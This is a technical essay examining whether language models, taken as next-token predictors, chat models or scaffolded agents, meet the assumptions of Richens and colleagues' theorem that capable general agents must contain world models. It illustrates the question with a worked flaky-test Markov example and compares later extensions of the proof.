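# Do frontier language models meet the assumptions of theorems that say capable agents must contain world models?

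## What the theorems claim and which language models are in question

A necessity theorem is a proof that any agent performing well enough on a stated set of tasks must have a certain structure or encode certain information. Most textbook results instead show that a certain structure is enough to perform well. For example, control theorists established decades ago that an agent can act optimally by keeping a model of its surroundings and planning with it. Nayebi (2026) observes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that this leaves open whether another agent could do as well without a model.

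In 2025 four researchers at Google DeepMind closed part of that gap. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent can reach a wide range of multi-step goals, its choices already contain a world model. By "world model" they mean an approximation of how the environment responds to actions: how likely each outcome is, given the present situation and what the agent does in it. An outsider who could only ask the agent what it would do, for one goal after another, could compute the approximation from the answers. The proof makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training, and the approximation has to get better as the goals get longer or the failures rarer. (The conference proceedings carry the work under a slightly different title and with one author fewer, as *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel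 (2025). It also had a forerunner in the good regulator theorem of 1970, a weaker result about controllers.)

However, the theorem's premises describe a small, orderly world. The theorem applies to a language model only if the model, or the software around it, meets those premises.

### The terms, on an unreliable test

A test is flaky if it gives inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code (*Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, 2026). *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, cites earlier research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) points out that when tests are flaky, a failure no longer shows that the code has a defect.

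Suppose a coding agent faces one flaky test and can do two things, rerun it or reset it. Stripped to its bones, the situation looks like this:

| State | "Rerun" leads to | "Reset" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| ready | passed (probability 0.7) or failed (0.3) | ready |
| passed | passed | ready |
| failed | failed | ready |

A *state* describes the situation at one moment fully enough that knowing the earlier past would not improve a forecast of what comes next. An *action* is something the agent can do. This environment has three states and two actions. The states, the actions and the probabilities in the table together make up a controlled Markov process, which is an environment with no reward attached. A *policy* is a rule that takes the history so far and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The policies in the theorem are goal-conditioned, meaning they also take a goal as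 input, so one agent can pursue many goals.

The *goals* are simple logical formulas. A sub-goal specifies some states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal consists of several sub-goals in a fixed order, and its depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals. For example, "Eventually reach failed, and after that eventually reach passed" has depth 2. Goals can also include alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine step by step or find an engineer. The better plan depends on each plan's odds of success, so a competent robot's choice carries information about those odds.

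*Regret*, written $\delta$, is the shortfall of the agent's success probability as a fraction of the best achievable one:

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\text{agent's probability of success}}{\text{best achievable probability of success}}$$

For the goal "be in passed at the next step", starting from ready, an agent that reruns the test fails three times in ten but still has a regret of zero, because no agent could do better. An agent that resets has a regret of 1.

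A bet on the test shows how regret connects to knowledge of the environment. The agent starts in ready, makes one opening move, and then has to run the test ten more times from ready. Opening with "reset" is a bet that at most six of those ten runs will pass, and opening with "rerun" is a bet that seven or more will. At a pass rate of 0.7, seven or more runs pass about 65% of the time, so an agent that takes the wrong side wins only 35% of the time and has a regret of about 0.46. If the line moves up by one, so that the sides are "at most seven" and "eight or more", the better bet flips, at roughly 62% to 38%. If an agent always takes the better side, we can infer from these two choices that the pass rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without asking the agent for an estimate. With more runs and more bets, the interval shrinks.

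In this example, a *world model* is an estimate of the entries in the table, chiefly the 0.7, to within a bounded error. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and uses it more broadly, for any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. By that standard, a system that can only tell a passed test from a failed one has a world model. Richens and colleagues explicitly distinguish their definition from representations of the state alone. Theirs also requires the dynamics, so showing that a language model has a world model in the broad sense doesn't show that it has one in their sense.

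### How people have cited the result for language models

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it contested whether language models have world models. It cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, for the view that models that generate text piece by piece lack them in principle. If a necessity theorem covered such models, their good performance would be strong evidence that they have world models, and nobody would have to look inside the network.

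Richens and colleagues had language models in mind. In their introduction, they attribute the field's turn towards general agents to the emergence in language models of the ability to perform new tasks with few or no examples. They say their class of goals includes instruction following. In their discussion, they present the theorem as support for the hypothesis that implicit world models explain the emergent abilities of foundation models (large models trained on broad data). But their experiments did not include a language model; they trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They also acknowledge that the proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully, and that it shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

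Others tend to leave out those qualifications when they cite the theorem. One example is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen language models. In the introduction, the team credits Richens and colleagues with proving that any agent able to generalize across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model, and presents world models "not merely as useful but as necessary for general-purpose agents". The phrase about a broad range of tasks hints at the competence premise, but the introduction doesn't mention a finite environment, full observation, a deterministic policy or goals written in logic, and the agents the team has in mind work in terminals, web browsers and phone apps. The team later cites the theorem again for the idea that an agent able to predict feedback before acting can in principle do no worse than one that can't. That may well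 be true, but the theorem doesn't compare two such agents. The Qwen team also built a language model trained to simulate environments, whereas the theorem concerns information already present in the policy of an agent that may never simulate anything.

A more careful extension, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google DeepMind itself, and Richens is a co-author. Its abstract states that agents achieving "language-conditioned intents" necessarily possess partial world models, meaning models that cover only some situations and actions. The formal theorem behind this claim still assumes a deterministic agent, tasks written in temporal logic, and an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The experiments do use a language model, on a simulated table with a robot arm and coloured blocks. The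 researchers prompted the model to predict the next arrangement of the blocks and used its predictions to guide a search. The predictions were more useful when the search considered only feasible moves. But the researchers didn't use the theorem's method of recovering a world model from the agent's choices among goals. The experiments therefore test whether a language model's predictions are useful, and leave open whether a language model satisfies the theorem's premises.

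### The systems that go by the name "language model"

The term "language model" covers systems that act in quite different ways, and how well the theorems' assumptions hold depends on the system.

The first stage of training produces a next-token predictor, or base model. Developers train a neural network on a vast body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. They don't give the network a goal. If a programmer feeds it a log of the flaky test, it continues the log, producing the next command and the next test result by the same process. Zhu points out that in a text where actions and observations alternate, the predictor serves as a policy when an action comes next and as a world model when an observation comes next. Zhu also warns that a model that produces plausible continuations may not accurately predict the results of an unfamiliar action.

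A chat model is a base model after further training. Developers typically first fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, each response is scored, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores come from human preferences for matters of taste, but a program can supply them for checkable tasks, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Training on checkable tasks is the closest to the theorem's setting, because it rewards the model for reaching a goal rather than for resembling a text. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name, capability improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. Still, a chat model that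 is shown the failed test can only recommend a rerun, which the user has to carry out.

A scaffolded agent is a language model, usually a chat model, inside software that feeds it observations, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. *Qwen-AgentWorld* defines an action as the agent's output at one turn, such as a shell command, and an observation as whatever the environment sends back, such as the command's output. The agent can itself rerun a test, read "failed", reset and try again. Developers also use reinforcement learning on this loop, in either a live environment, such as a terminal or search engine, or a simulated one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* characterizes such agents by their capacity for perception, planning, memory and execution. The theorem's long-horizon goals seem to fit these systems most naturally, since the *International AI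 Safety Report 2026* describes substantial progress on agents that carry out longer multi-step tasks with less human oversight.

A scaffolded agent can hold some of its information about its environment outside the network. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes current systems as having pieces of a world model in the prompts, the model's weights, searchable document stores, the tools and the controlling code. If the pass rate of 0.7 is in a notes file that the scaffold pastes into every prompt, the whole agent may bet correctly on the test while the network alone would not.

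### Exact fit, near fit, and a different theorem

Asking whether the assumptions fit can mean asking whether they are literally true. The theorem requires, for instance, that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. A real test may leave behind a stale cache or a half-finished database entry that makes the next run more likely to fail, even though none of the three states records it. The assumption is then false, and the theorem doesn't show whether the agent has a world model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a world model and still violate their competence condition, for example because it plans badly. If literal truth were the only standard, hardly any deployed robot, thermostat or other system would pass.

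The premises may still hold closely enough for the bound to survive. It would be surprising if a pass rate that drifts only between 0.69 and 0.71 invalidated the whole result, but the claim that small violations do little damage has to be proved or tested. Nayebi proves one such claim about interpreting the recovered model causally. If the transition probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ from those that deliberate interventions would produce, the error bound increases by $\varepsilon$. For the competence premise, the evidence is experimental. The agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, yet the recovered transition probabilities had a low average error. This is encouraging for a 20-state environment, but it would be rash to assume the same for a software repository.

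One can also replace the original theorem with one that has weaker premises. The original proof requires a deterministic agent, whereas language models usually sample their output at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the proof to agents that randomize, provided the regret stays below one half, but the resulting estimate is less accurate. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is uniformly competent, and cite the uneven performance of language-model agents in support. They therefore certify one transition at a time, so a certificate for "rerun" from ready would cover only the 0.7 in the table. Nayebi requires low regret only on average over the goals, and allows hidden states. With hidden states, however, low regret implies that the agent's memory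 must distinguish between histories that call for sufficiently different predictions, not that anyone can recover the transition probabilities. Anyone who answers a failed premise by citing one of these later proofs must also adopt its conclusion, which may be much narrower than "general agents contain world models".

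## The original theorem, premise by premise

Theorem 1, the main result of Richens and colleagues, rests on premises about the environment, the goals and the agent. Knowing how the proof uses each premise makes it easier to judge how its failure would affect the result.

### The environment

Assumption 1 in the paper describes a controlled Markov process that is finite, communicating and stationary, with at least two actions. A finite process has finitely many states and actions. In a communicating process, for any two states, some sequence of actions has a nonzero probability of leading from the first to the second. The body of the paper uses "irreducible" for this property, while the appendix uses "communicating". In a stationary process, the transition probabilities don't change over time.

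The flaky test meets all of these conditions. It has three states and two actions, the table never changes, and an agent stuck in the failed state can reset and rerun until the test passes. But no fixed list of actions guarantees a pass, because each rerun has a three in ten chance of failing. Lu and colleagues restate the assumption as requiring a finite sequence of actions that reaches the target with probability 1, which, read literally, would exclude the flaky test.

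Richens and colleagues can assume less because of their first lemma. The agent plans a route to the target in which every step has some chance of working. If a step goes wrong, the agent plans again from its new state. With finitely many states, the chance of success per attempt can't shrink towards zero, so an agent with unlimited attempts eventually arrives with probability 1. A single irreversible step, such as deleting the only copy of a repository, would invalidate this argument.

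### The goals

The three times a sub-goal can specify (Now, Next and Eventually) come from linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. Engineers use it to specify tasks for robots and software. Richens and colleagues leave out exact deadlines, such as "in precisely three steps", because meeting them would require a lot of control over the environment. When a goal joins several sequences with "or", its depth is the length of the longest sequence.

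The result depends on how Richens and colleagues define a sequence of sub-goals. Once the agent has achieved one sub-goal, the next one is due, and missing it fails the whole goal. Take the goal "eventually run the test from ready, and at the next step be in passed". Under this rule the first run counts, so the best achievable probability of success is 0.7, the test's pass rate. If the agent could reset and rerun the test until it passed, it would succeed with probability 1 whatever the pass rate, so its success would not reveal that rate.

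Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The flaky test has six state-action pairs, which form 64 possible sets. With three times to choose from, that gives 192 sub-goals and 36,864 sequences of two sub-goals. Since "or" can join any selection of these sequences, there are more than $2^{36{,}864}$ goals of depth 2, though many are equivalent.

### The agent

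The goal-conditioned policy observes the full state and is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. It may use the whole history or only the current state.

The competence premise is a regret bound. For every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, and from every possible starting state, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi),$$

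where the maximum runs over all policies. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about the agent's quality. It need not have consistent preferences, and it need not plan. They count this as an advantage over older theorems that start from axioms of rationality, which current AI systems don't satisfy.

### The bound

Write $P$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P$ for the estimate. Theorem 1 holds that, for any depth $n$ greater than 1, the policy of such an agent fully determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

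$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. So if an agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on every goal of up to 101 ordered sub-goals, an outsider can estimate the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.1.

A worse agent can yield an equally accurate model if it keeps its regret bound on longer goals. With $\delta = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 requires goals of depth 501, and with $\delta = 0.99$ it requires a depth of 5,001. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough. This is correct, but the requirement is stricter than "high failure rate" suggests, because the agent must maintain its fixed fraction of the best possible performance on every one of those long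 goals.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If $P = 0.01$, with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.5$ as before, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could treat that transition as impossible and still meet the premise. When $P$ is exactly 0 or 1, the bound is zero, so the estimate is exact.

### How to read a probability off a policy

The proof gives a procedure for an outsider who can query the policy. It uses either-or goals like the bet on the flaky test from the previous section, where opening with "reset" means betting on at most $k$ passes and opening with "rerun" means betting on more than $k$. After the opening move, the agent has to run the test $N$ times from ready. (The paper uses $n$ for both the depth and the number of tries, so I use $N$ for the tries.) The opening move is one sub-goal, and each try adds two more, which are to eventually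 be in ready and rerun, and then to see the required result at the next step. The depth is therefore $2N+1$, or 21 for ten runs.

After the opening move, the agent has no influence on its odds. It must run the test from ready, chance decides the result, and it can always get back to ready for another run. The number of passes $X$ therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the best achievable probability of winning the "at most $k$" side is

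$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{N}{r} P^r (1-P)^{N-r}.$$

With ten runs and a pass rate of 0.7, the bets near the middle look like this:

| $k$ | At most $k$ passes | More than $k$ passes | Better side | Regret for taking the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 | 0.82 |

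The outsider raises $k$ from zero and records the smallest value, $k^*$, at which the agent takes the "at most" side. An optimal agent switches between $k=6$ and $k=7$, so $k^* = 7$. Dividing $k^*$ by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.7. For the tighter bound on nearly optimal agents, the proof first subtracts one half from $k^*$, which gives 0.65. The outsider needs to see only the agent's opening moves, not the test itself.

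The last column of the table shows how much freedom a non-optimal agent has. With $\delta = 0.2$, every wrong choice falls short of optimal by more than the premise permits, so the agent must switch exactly where an optimal agent would. With $\delta = 0.5$, the premise permits wrong choices at $k=6$ and $k=7$ but nowhere else, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Theorem 1 gives a looser bound here, guaranteeing only an error below about 0.2.

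The general bound follows from the same reasoning. If the agent takes the "at most" side at $k^*$, that side must have at least $1-\delta$ times the odds of the other. It took the opposite side one step earlier, which gives a second inequality. Together they amount to

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0$ the fraction is one half, and the two conditions together define the median of the distribution. For $\delta = 0.5$ it is one third, so $k^*$ may stray from the median but not far into either tail. To turn this into a distance, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality: a random quantity lands $t$ or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the mean. Combining this with the fraction gives $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$. The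 standard deviation of the share of passes is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$, so

$$\left|\frac{k^*}{N} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}},$$

and substituting $N = (n-1)/2$ produces Theorem 1.

Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound, and the actual error is smaller for good agents. The median of a binomial distribution is never more than 1 away from $NP$, so an optimal agent's switch point gives the pass rate to within $1/N$. At depth 101, the error is at most 0.02, whereas the general formula allows 0.07 for $P=0.5$ and $\delta = 0$. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, Richens and colleagues show that the error scales as $\mathcal{O}(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + \mathcal{O}(1/n)$.

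The recipe uses only a small fraction of the goals that the theorem mentions. Nayebi puts the number on the order of $n|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{S}|$ are the numbers of actions and states. For ten runs of the flaky test, that is about 180 bets, while there are $2^{36{,}864}$ goals of depth 2 alone. So the agent doesn't have to be good at everything for the proof to work, but it does have to be good at some odd things. For example, "at most six passes in ten runs", written as a logical formula, is a list of 848 possible orders of passes and failures, joined by "or", and the other side of the bet is a list of 176.

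Richens and colleagues also give a simpler procedure with weaker error bounds, which they used in their experiments. Each side of the bet is a single sequence, for example ten passes in a row against $k$ failures in a row. At a pass rate of 0.7, the probability is 0.028 for ten straight passes, 0.09 for two straight failures and 0.027 for three. An optimal agent therefore bets on the failures at $k=2$ and on the passes at $k=3$. Solving $P^{10} = (1-P)^{2.5}$, with the exponent halfway between 2 and 3, gives an estimated pass rate of 0.72. Lu and colleagues use another variant, "exactly $r$ passes" against "exactly $r+1$". Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would work too, including some that aren't logical goals of this kind.

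### The job of each premise

| Premise | Where the proof uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | The chance of getting back to the tested state stays above a fixed minimum on every attempt | The agent might never return, and the odds would depend on the journey |
| Communicating | The agent can always return for the next try | A dead end can cut the tries short |
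| Stationary, and Markov | All tries share one probability and are independent, so the successes are binomial | The switch point reflects a mixture of probabilities |
| At least two actions | The opening move marks the agent's side of the bet | The agent can't place a bet |
| Strict sequences joined by "or" | The goal counts successes in the first $N$ tries | Retries can hide the probability |
| Goal-conditioned policy | The outsider changes $k$ and keeps everything else the same | There is only one choice to read |
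| Deterministic policy | Each bet produces one definite opening move | The switch point becomes a gradual shift in frequencies |
| Full observation | One transition probability fixes the odds of both sides | The odds mix several hidden states |
| Regret below $\delta$, with $\delta < 1$ | The opening move implies an inequality between the two sides | The choice carries no information about the odds |
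| Depth well above 1 | The goal has room for many tries | The bound becomes too loose to be useful |

Richens and colleagues assume determinism and full observation "for simplicity", but Cifuentes points out that the proof relies on both. Determinism is fairly easy to replace, because someone who can see the probability of each first action can look for the point where it crosses one half. Full observation is harder to replace because, as Nayebi explains, different hidden dynamics can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given depth.

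Several other premises matter only because they support the bets. For example, the environment is not communicating if the agent can't return to some distant corner of it after leaving. But the recipe would still work for the flaky test, provided the agent can always get back to ready and does well enough on those bets. This reading goes beyond the theorem as stated, but it follows from the proof, which examines one transition at a time.

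### Agents that care only about the next step

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, which could be a weakness of the proof or could mean that agents with such short horizons need no world model. Theorem 2 shows that the second explanation is right for myopic agents, whose every goal is to be in one of certain states at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for all of these goals, its policy places no bound on any transition probability.

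To choose well, a myopic agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach each set of target states. For example, if it is asked to move from ready to passed in one step, it reruns the test, because resetting never leads to passed. It would do this whether the pass rate were 0.99 or 0.01, so an observer can infer from the choice how the actions rank, but not how likely they are to succeed. The proof generalizes this with an extreme case, an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then tied for best, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

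Theorem 2 concerns what an agent must have to perform well. A myopic agent may still have a complete model of its environment, perhaps because its designers gave it one, but nobody could establish this from its success at one-step goals. The result also assumes that the outsider knows none of the transition probabilities beforehand. If the flaky test had a third action known to lead to the passed state exactly half the time, and an optimal agent chose to rerun the test instead, the outsider could infer that the pass rate was at least 0.5.

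The goal "eventually reach passed" has depth 1 but isn't myopic, so Theorem 2 doesn't cover it and Theorem 1 gives no useful bound. In the flaky test, this goal would reveal little, since any agent that keeps trying achieves it with probability 1. The proof's bets start at depth 3, which allows one try, and that try shows only whether a pass is more likely than a failure.

### What it means for a policy to contain a model

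When Richens and colleagues write that a policy contains a world model, they mean that someone could compute the transition probabilities from the policy to within the bound. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that this person must also know that the policy performs well. An agent might switch at $k=7$ on every test out of habit, so its switch point is evidence about a test's pass rate only if its bets are good ones for that test.

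An agent could handle the ten-run bets by following a rule on a card, taking the "more than" side whenever $k$ is 6 or lower and the "at most" side otherwise. The card contains the pass rate in the theorem's sense, to within a bounded error, even though the agent doesn't simulate anything and no number on the card is a probability. The card therefore fits Richens and colleagues' description of learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model.

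Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows, and they acknowledge that it may never plan with the model. They were less careful in their publicity. In the lay summary for the conference, they wrote that the result implies "no capability without understanding", and on their poster they put the equation "Agents = World models". The agent with the card has a capability and a world model in the required sense, but few people would say it has understanding.

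The information may also be spread across many inputs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the agent in these theorems as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and the outsider recovers the world model by querying that mapping at different inputs. A single answer may reveal very little. If an optimal agent faces only the bet at $k=3$ and takes the "more than" side, the outsider learns only that the pass rate is above about 0.36. To reach the estimate of 0.7, the outsider has to compare the agent's answers to several bets. The same paper also studies agents that don't receive a label for the task they face, so any information about the world has to be in their memory.

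The recipe needs only the agent's choices, so it would work on a system whose weights are private. Interpretability researchers usually look for a world model by training a second model, called a probe, to read features of the world from a network's internal activations. A network's choices are a function of its activations, so anything recoverable from the choices must be in the activations too. The converse doesn't hold, since a probe might find knowledge of the pass rate in an agent that bets badly.

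Even a perfectly recovered table leaves some causal questions open. If a state consists of two variables, such as the content of a cache and the load on a server, the transition probabilities generally don't show which one influences the other within a single step. Nayebi shows that the table doesn't generally determine the answers to counterfactual questions either. Suppose a test has just failed after a rerun. Someone who knows how often each available action leads to a pass still can't work out whether a different action would have succeeded on that occasion.

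### Recovering what the agent believes

Theorem 1 is about the real environment. An agent with false beliefs will usually violate the regret bound, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. For example, an agent convinced that the flaky test passes nine times in ten takes the "more than" side up to $k=8$, where its actual chance of winning is 0.149 and its regret is 0.82.

Richens and colleagues offer a variant for this case that replaces the real environment in the competence premise with the agent's own model. The agent must then come within a factor of $1-\delta$ of the best policy, as judged by that model. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the same procedure now returns the agent's beliefs. The overconfident agent switches at $k=9$, so the estimate is 0.9, which matches what the agent believes about the test but not how the test actually behaves.

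The variant can't show that an agent has a world model, because it assumes one. It belongs with the representation theorems of decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, which prove that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it maximized expected utility under some set of beliefs. Savage's theorem needs a full ranking of the available actions, while the variant needs only the agent's chosen action and allows some inconsistency.

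Richens and colleagues use the comparison to defend their focus on real dynamics. An observer may be able to fit beliefs and desires to an agent that acts entirely at random, but that wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything about its environment. In Theorem 1, the estimate has to match the real dynamics, and an observer can measure the agent's competence.

### The good regulator theorem

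The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that any regulator that is both maximally successful and maximally simple must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two match in structure. The title omits the simplicity condition, which matters because a needlessly complicated regulator may succeed without matching the system's structure.

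Richens and colleagues have a more basic objection. They read the theorem as showing that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimizes the entropy of its environment (roughly, how unpredictable the environment's state is) must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the system, but a policy that takes the same action in every state is also deterministic. Richens and colleagues cite *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, in which John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen on a mathematical paper.

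In the flaky-test example, such a "model" need not contain anything about the pass rate. An agent that always resets keeps the environment in ready forever, so the entropy is zero and the agent is a perfect regulator, but its policy would be the same whatever the pass rate. Nayebi connects this with the myopic case, where constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail once a goal takes several coordinated steps. When given any of the ten-run bets, the same agent never runs the test, so its probability of success is zero, its regret is 1, and the competence premise of Theorem 1 rules it out.

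## What counts as the agent, the state and the action for a language model

The flaky test came with a ready-made list of states and actions. A language model has no such list. It takes in text and puts out text, so anyone who wants to apply Theorem 1 to it must first decide what the state is, what counts as an action, and where the agent stops and its environment begins. For a coding agent working on the test, there are three natural descriptions:

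| Description | State | Action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the text so far | the next token | the token joins the text |
| Turn | the conversation so far | a whole message | a user or a tool replies |
| Computer | the condition of the machine and of whatever it is connected to | a command | the machine carries out the command |

All three accurately describe the same run of the same program. But they don't all satisfy Assumption 1, and an outsider would recover a world model of something different in each case.

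### Tokens

The token description is the closest to what the network computes, and researchers often use it when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The environment is only the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. If the text is "run the" and the model picks "test", the next state is "run the test" with probability 1.

Text only grows, so the agent never returns to any state, and the process isn't communicating. If we draw the states as a graph, as Cifuentes does, with an arrow wherever some action can lead from one state to another, we get a tree whose arrows all point away from the prompt. Capping the text's length makes the number of states finite, but only by adding dead ends.

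The proof needs returns, because a bet on ten tries requires the agent to take the same action in the same state ten times. Here it can do so only once. For any bet with two or more tries, the best achievable probability of success is therefore zero on both sides, and the competence premise becomes

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\times 0 = 0.$$

Every agent meets the regret bound on all of these bets, even one that types at random. A language model therefore meets it trivially, and an outsider learns nothing from the model's first actions. Agents can fail at some other goals, but the proof doesn't use them. For example, an agent starting from "run" can eventually reach the text "run the test", but it fails at that goal if it writes "run away".

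With a fixed sliding window, the agent can return to earlier states. The state is only the last $L$ tokens, and each new token pushes out the oldest. For example, if the only tokens are a and b and the window holds two, the states are aa, ab, ba and bb, and the agent gets from aa to bb by writing b twice. In general, it can reach any window from any other by writing it out, which takes at most $L$ steps. This process is finite, stationary, Markov and communicating, so Assumption 1 holds and Theorem 1 applies.

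The outsider recovers an exact table, because every transition probability is 0 or 1. But the table only lists facts such as "writing b in window ab gives bb", which the outsider already knew from the definition of the window. An agent could win all of the proof's bets by copying out strings on request, without any information about tests, users or anything else outside the text.

Real context windows usually contain more than the model's own output. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games for AI agents, and its official scaffold at the time discarded the oldest messages, including the game's responses to the agent's moves, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When text from outside enters the window, the next state no longer depends only on the model's token. In the flaky-test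 case, the effect of almost every token is still certain, but after the token that completes the rerun command, the next text is "passed" or "failed". The 0.7 probability applies only at that point, which suggests treating everything the model writes up to then as one action.

### Turns

In the turn description, an action is a whole message and the transition is the reply. The transition probabilities now carry information about the world, because they describe how tools respond to an agent or how a user responds to a chat model. For example, they include how likely a user is to write "it failed again" after the model suggests a rerun.

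If the state is the whole conversation, the Markov property holds automatically, because the state already includes everything said earlier that could help forecast the reply. A limit on the length of messages and conversations also makes the process finite, though enormous. But the process can never return to an earlier state. Once a conversation contains two failed runs, for example, it can't go back to containing only one. The turn description with full conversations therefore has the same defect as growing text, and the bets are just as empty.

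One could instead define the state as only the latest message. The agent can then return to an earlier state, because a message such as "failed" can recur. But the Markov property may not hold, because a user who has received the same useless advice three times will probably react differently from one who hears it for the first time. Including more of the past in the state makes the Markov property more likely to hold, but it also makes returns rarer.

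The flaky test avoids this conflict. We can sort all possible conversations about it into three bins: ready, passed and failed. Within a bin, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect what happens next, so the bins form a controlled Markov process. Theorem 1 applies to the bins even though the agent reads a longer text each time, because the proof uses only the agent's first action and its probability of success. Extending this to other tasks requires finding suitable bins, and neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes offers a method for doing so. It seems feasible for a simple tool, but I doubt that any short list of bins would work for a human user. Richens and colleagues expect the constraints on capable agents to be stronger when the dynamics are non-Markovian, but they don't prove it.

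Human users also make the other premises hard to meet. A user learns during a conversation, and the population of users changes over the years, so the probabilities of their replies drift. A user who has learned a secret can't forget it on request. After a user closes the window, no message from the model can lead to another state.

When a conversation in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and continues, which OpenAI calls compaction. The text given to the model could then return to an earlier form if two stretches of work happened to produce the same summary, but the user and the tools wouldn't return to their earlier condition.

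### The computer and the wider world

The state could also be the condition of the computer itself, meaning its files, memory and running programs. A terminal shows the agent only a small part of this, which violates the assumption of full observation. If the agent could see everything, that assumption would hold. A machine with fixed storage has finitely many configurations. If nothing outside can affect it, the probability of each next configuration depends only on the current one, so the process is finite and Markov.

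If the state includes the machine's clock, an agent can never return to an exact earlier state, because the clock shows a later time even after the agent has undone all its changes. We therefore have to leave the clock out of the state. This is harmless unless something depends on the date, such as a security certificate that is about to expire.

Once the machine has a network connection, the state has to include other machines and the people who use them. If the agent sends an email, the recipient learns something that no command can undo. The process can't return to its earlier state, so it isn't communicating. If the state were defined as only the agent's own mailbox, deleting the message from the "sent" folder would restore the earlier state, but the Markov property would fail. A reply may arrive the next day in the mailbox that sent the message and not in an identical-looking mailbox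 that never did.

On a literal reading, an environment remains communicating even if the agent can delete a file that has no backup, though most people would call the deletion irreversible. The communicating condition only requires some way back, and an agent that can write files can retype the lost contents byte for byte. The theorem's goals even supply those contents, because a goal specifies its target states in full, including the file. In practice, the agent is told to "restore the file" without being given the contents, and fails. The best possible policy types the right bytes, so the failure counts as regret and is attributed to the agent's competence rather than to the environment.

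The requirement that the process be communicating is easiest to meet in a container, an isolated software environment that can be restored to a saved image. If the agent has a command that reliably restores the image from any state, it can get from any state reachable from the image to any other by resetting first. This makes the process communicating on all those states.

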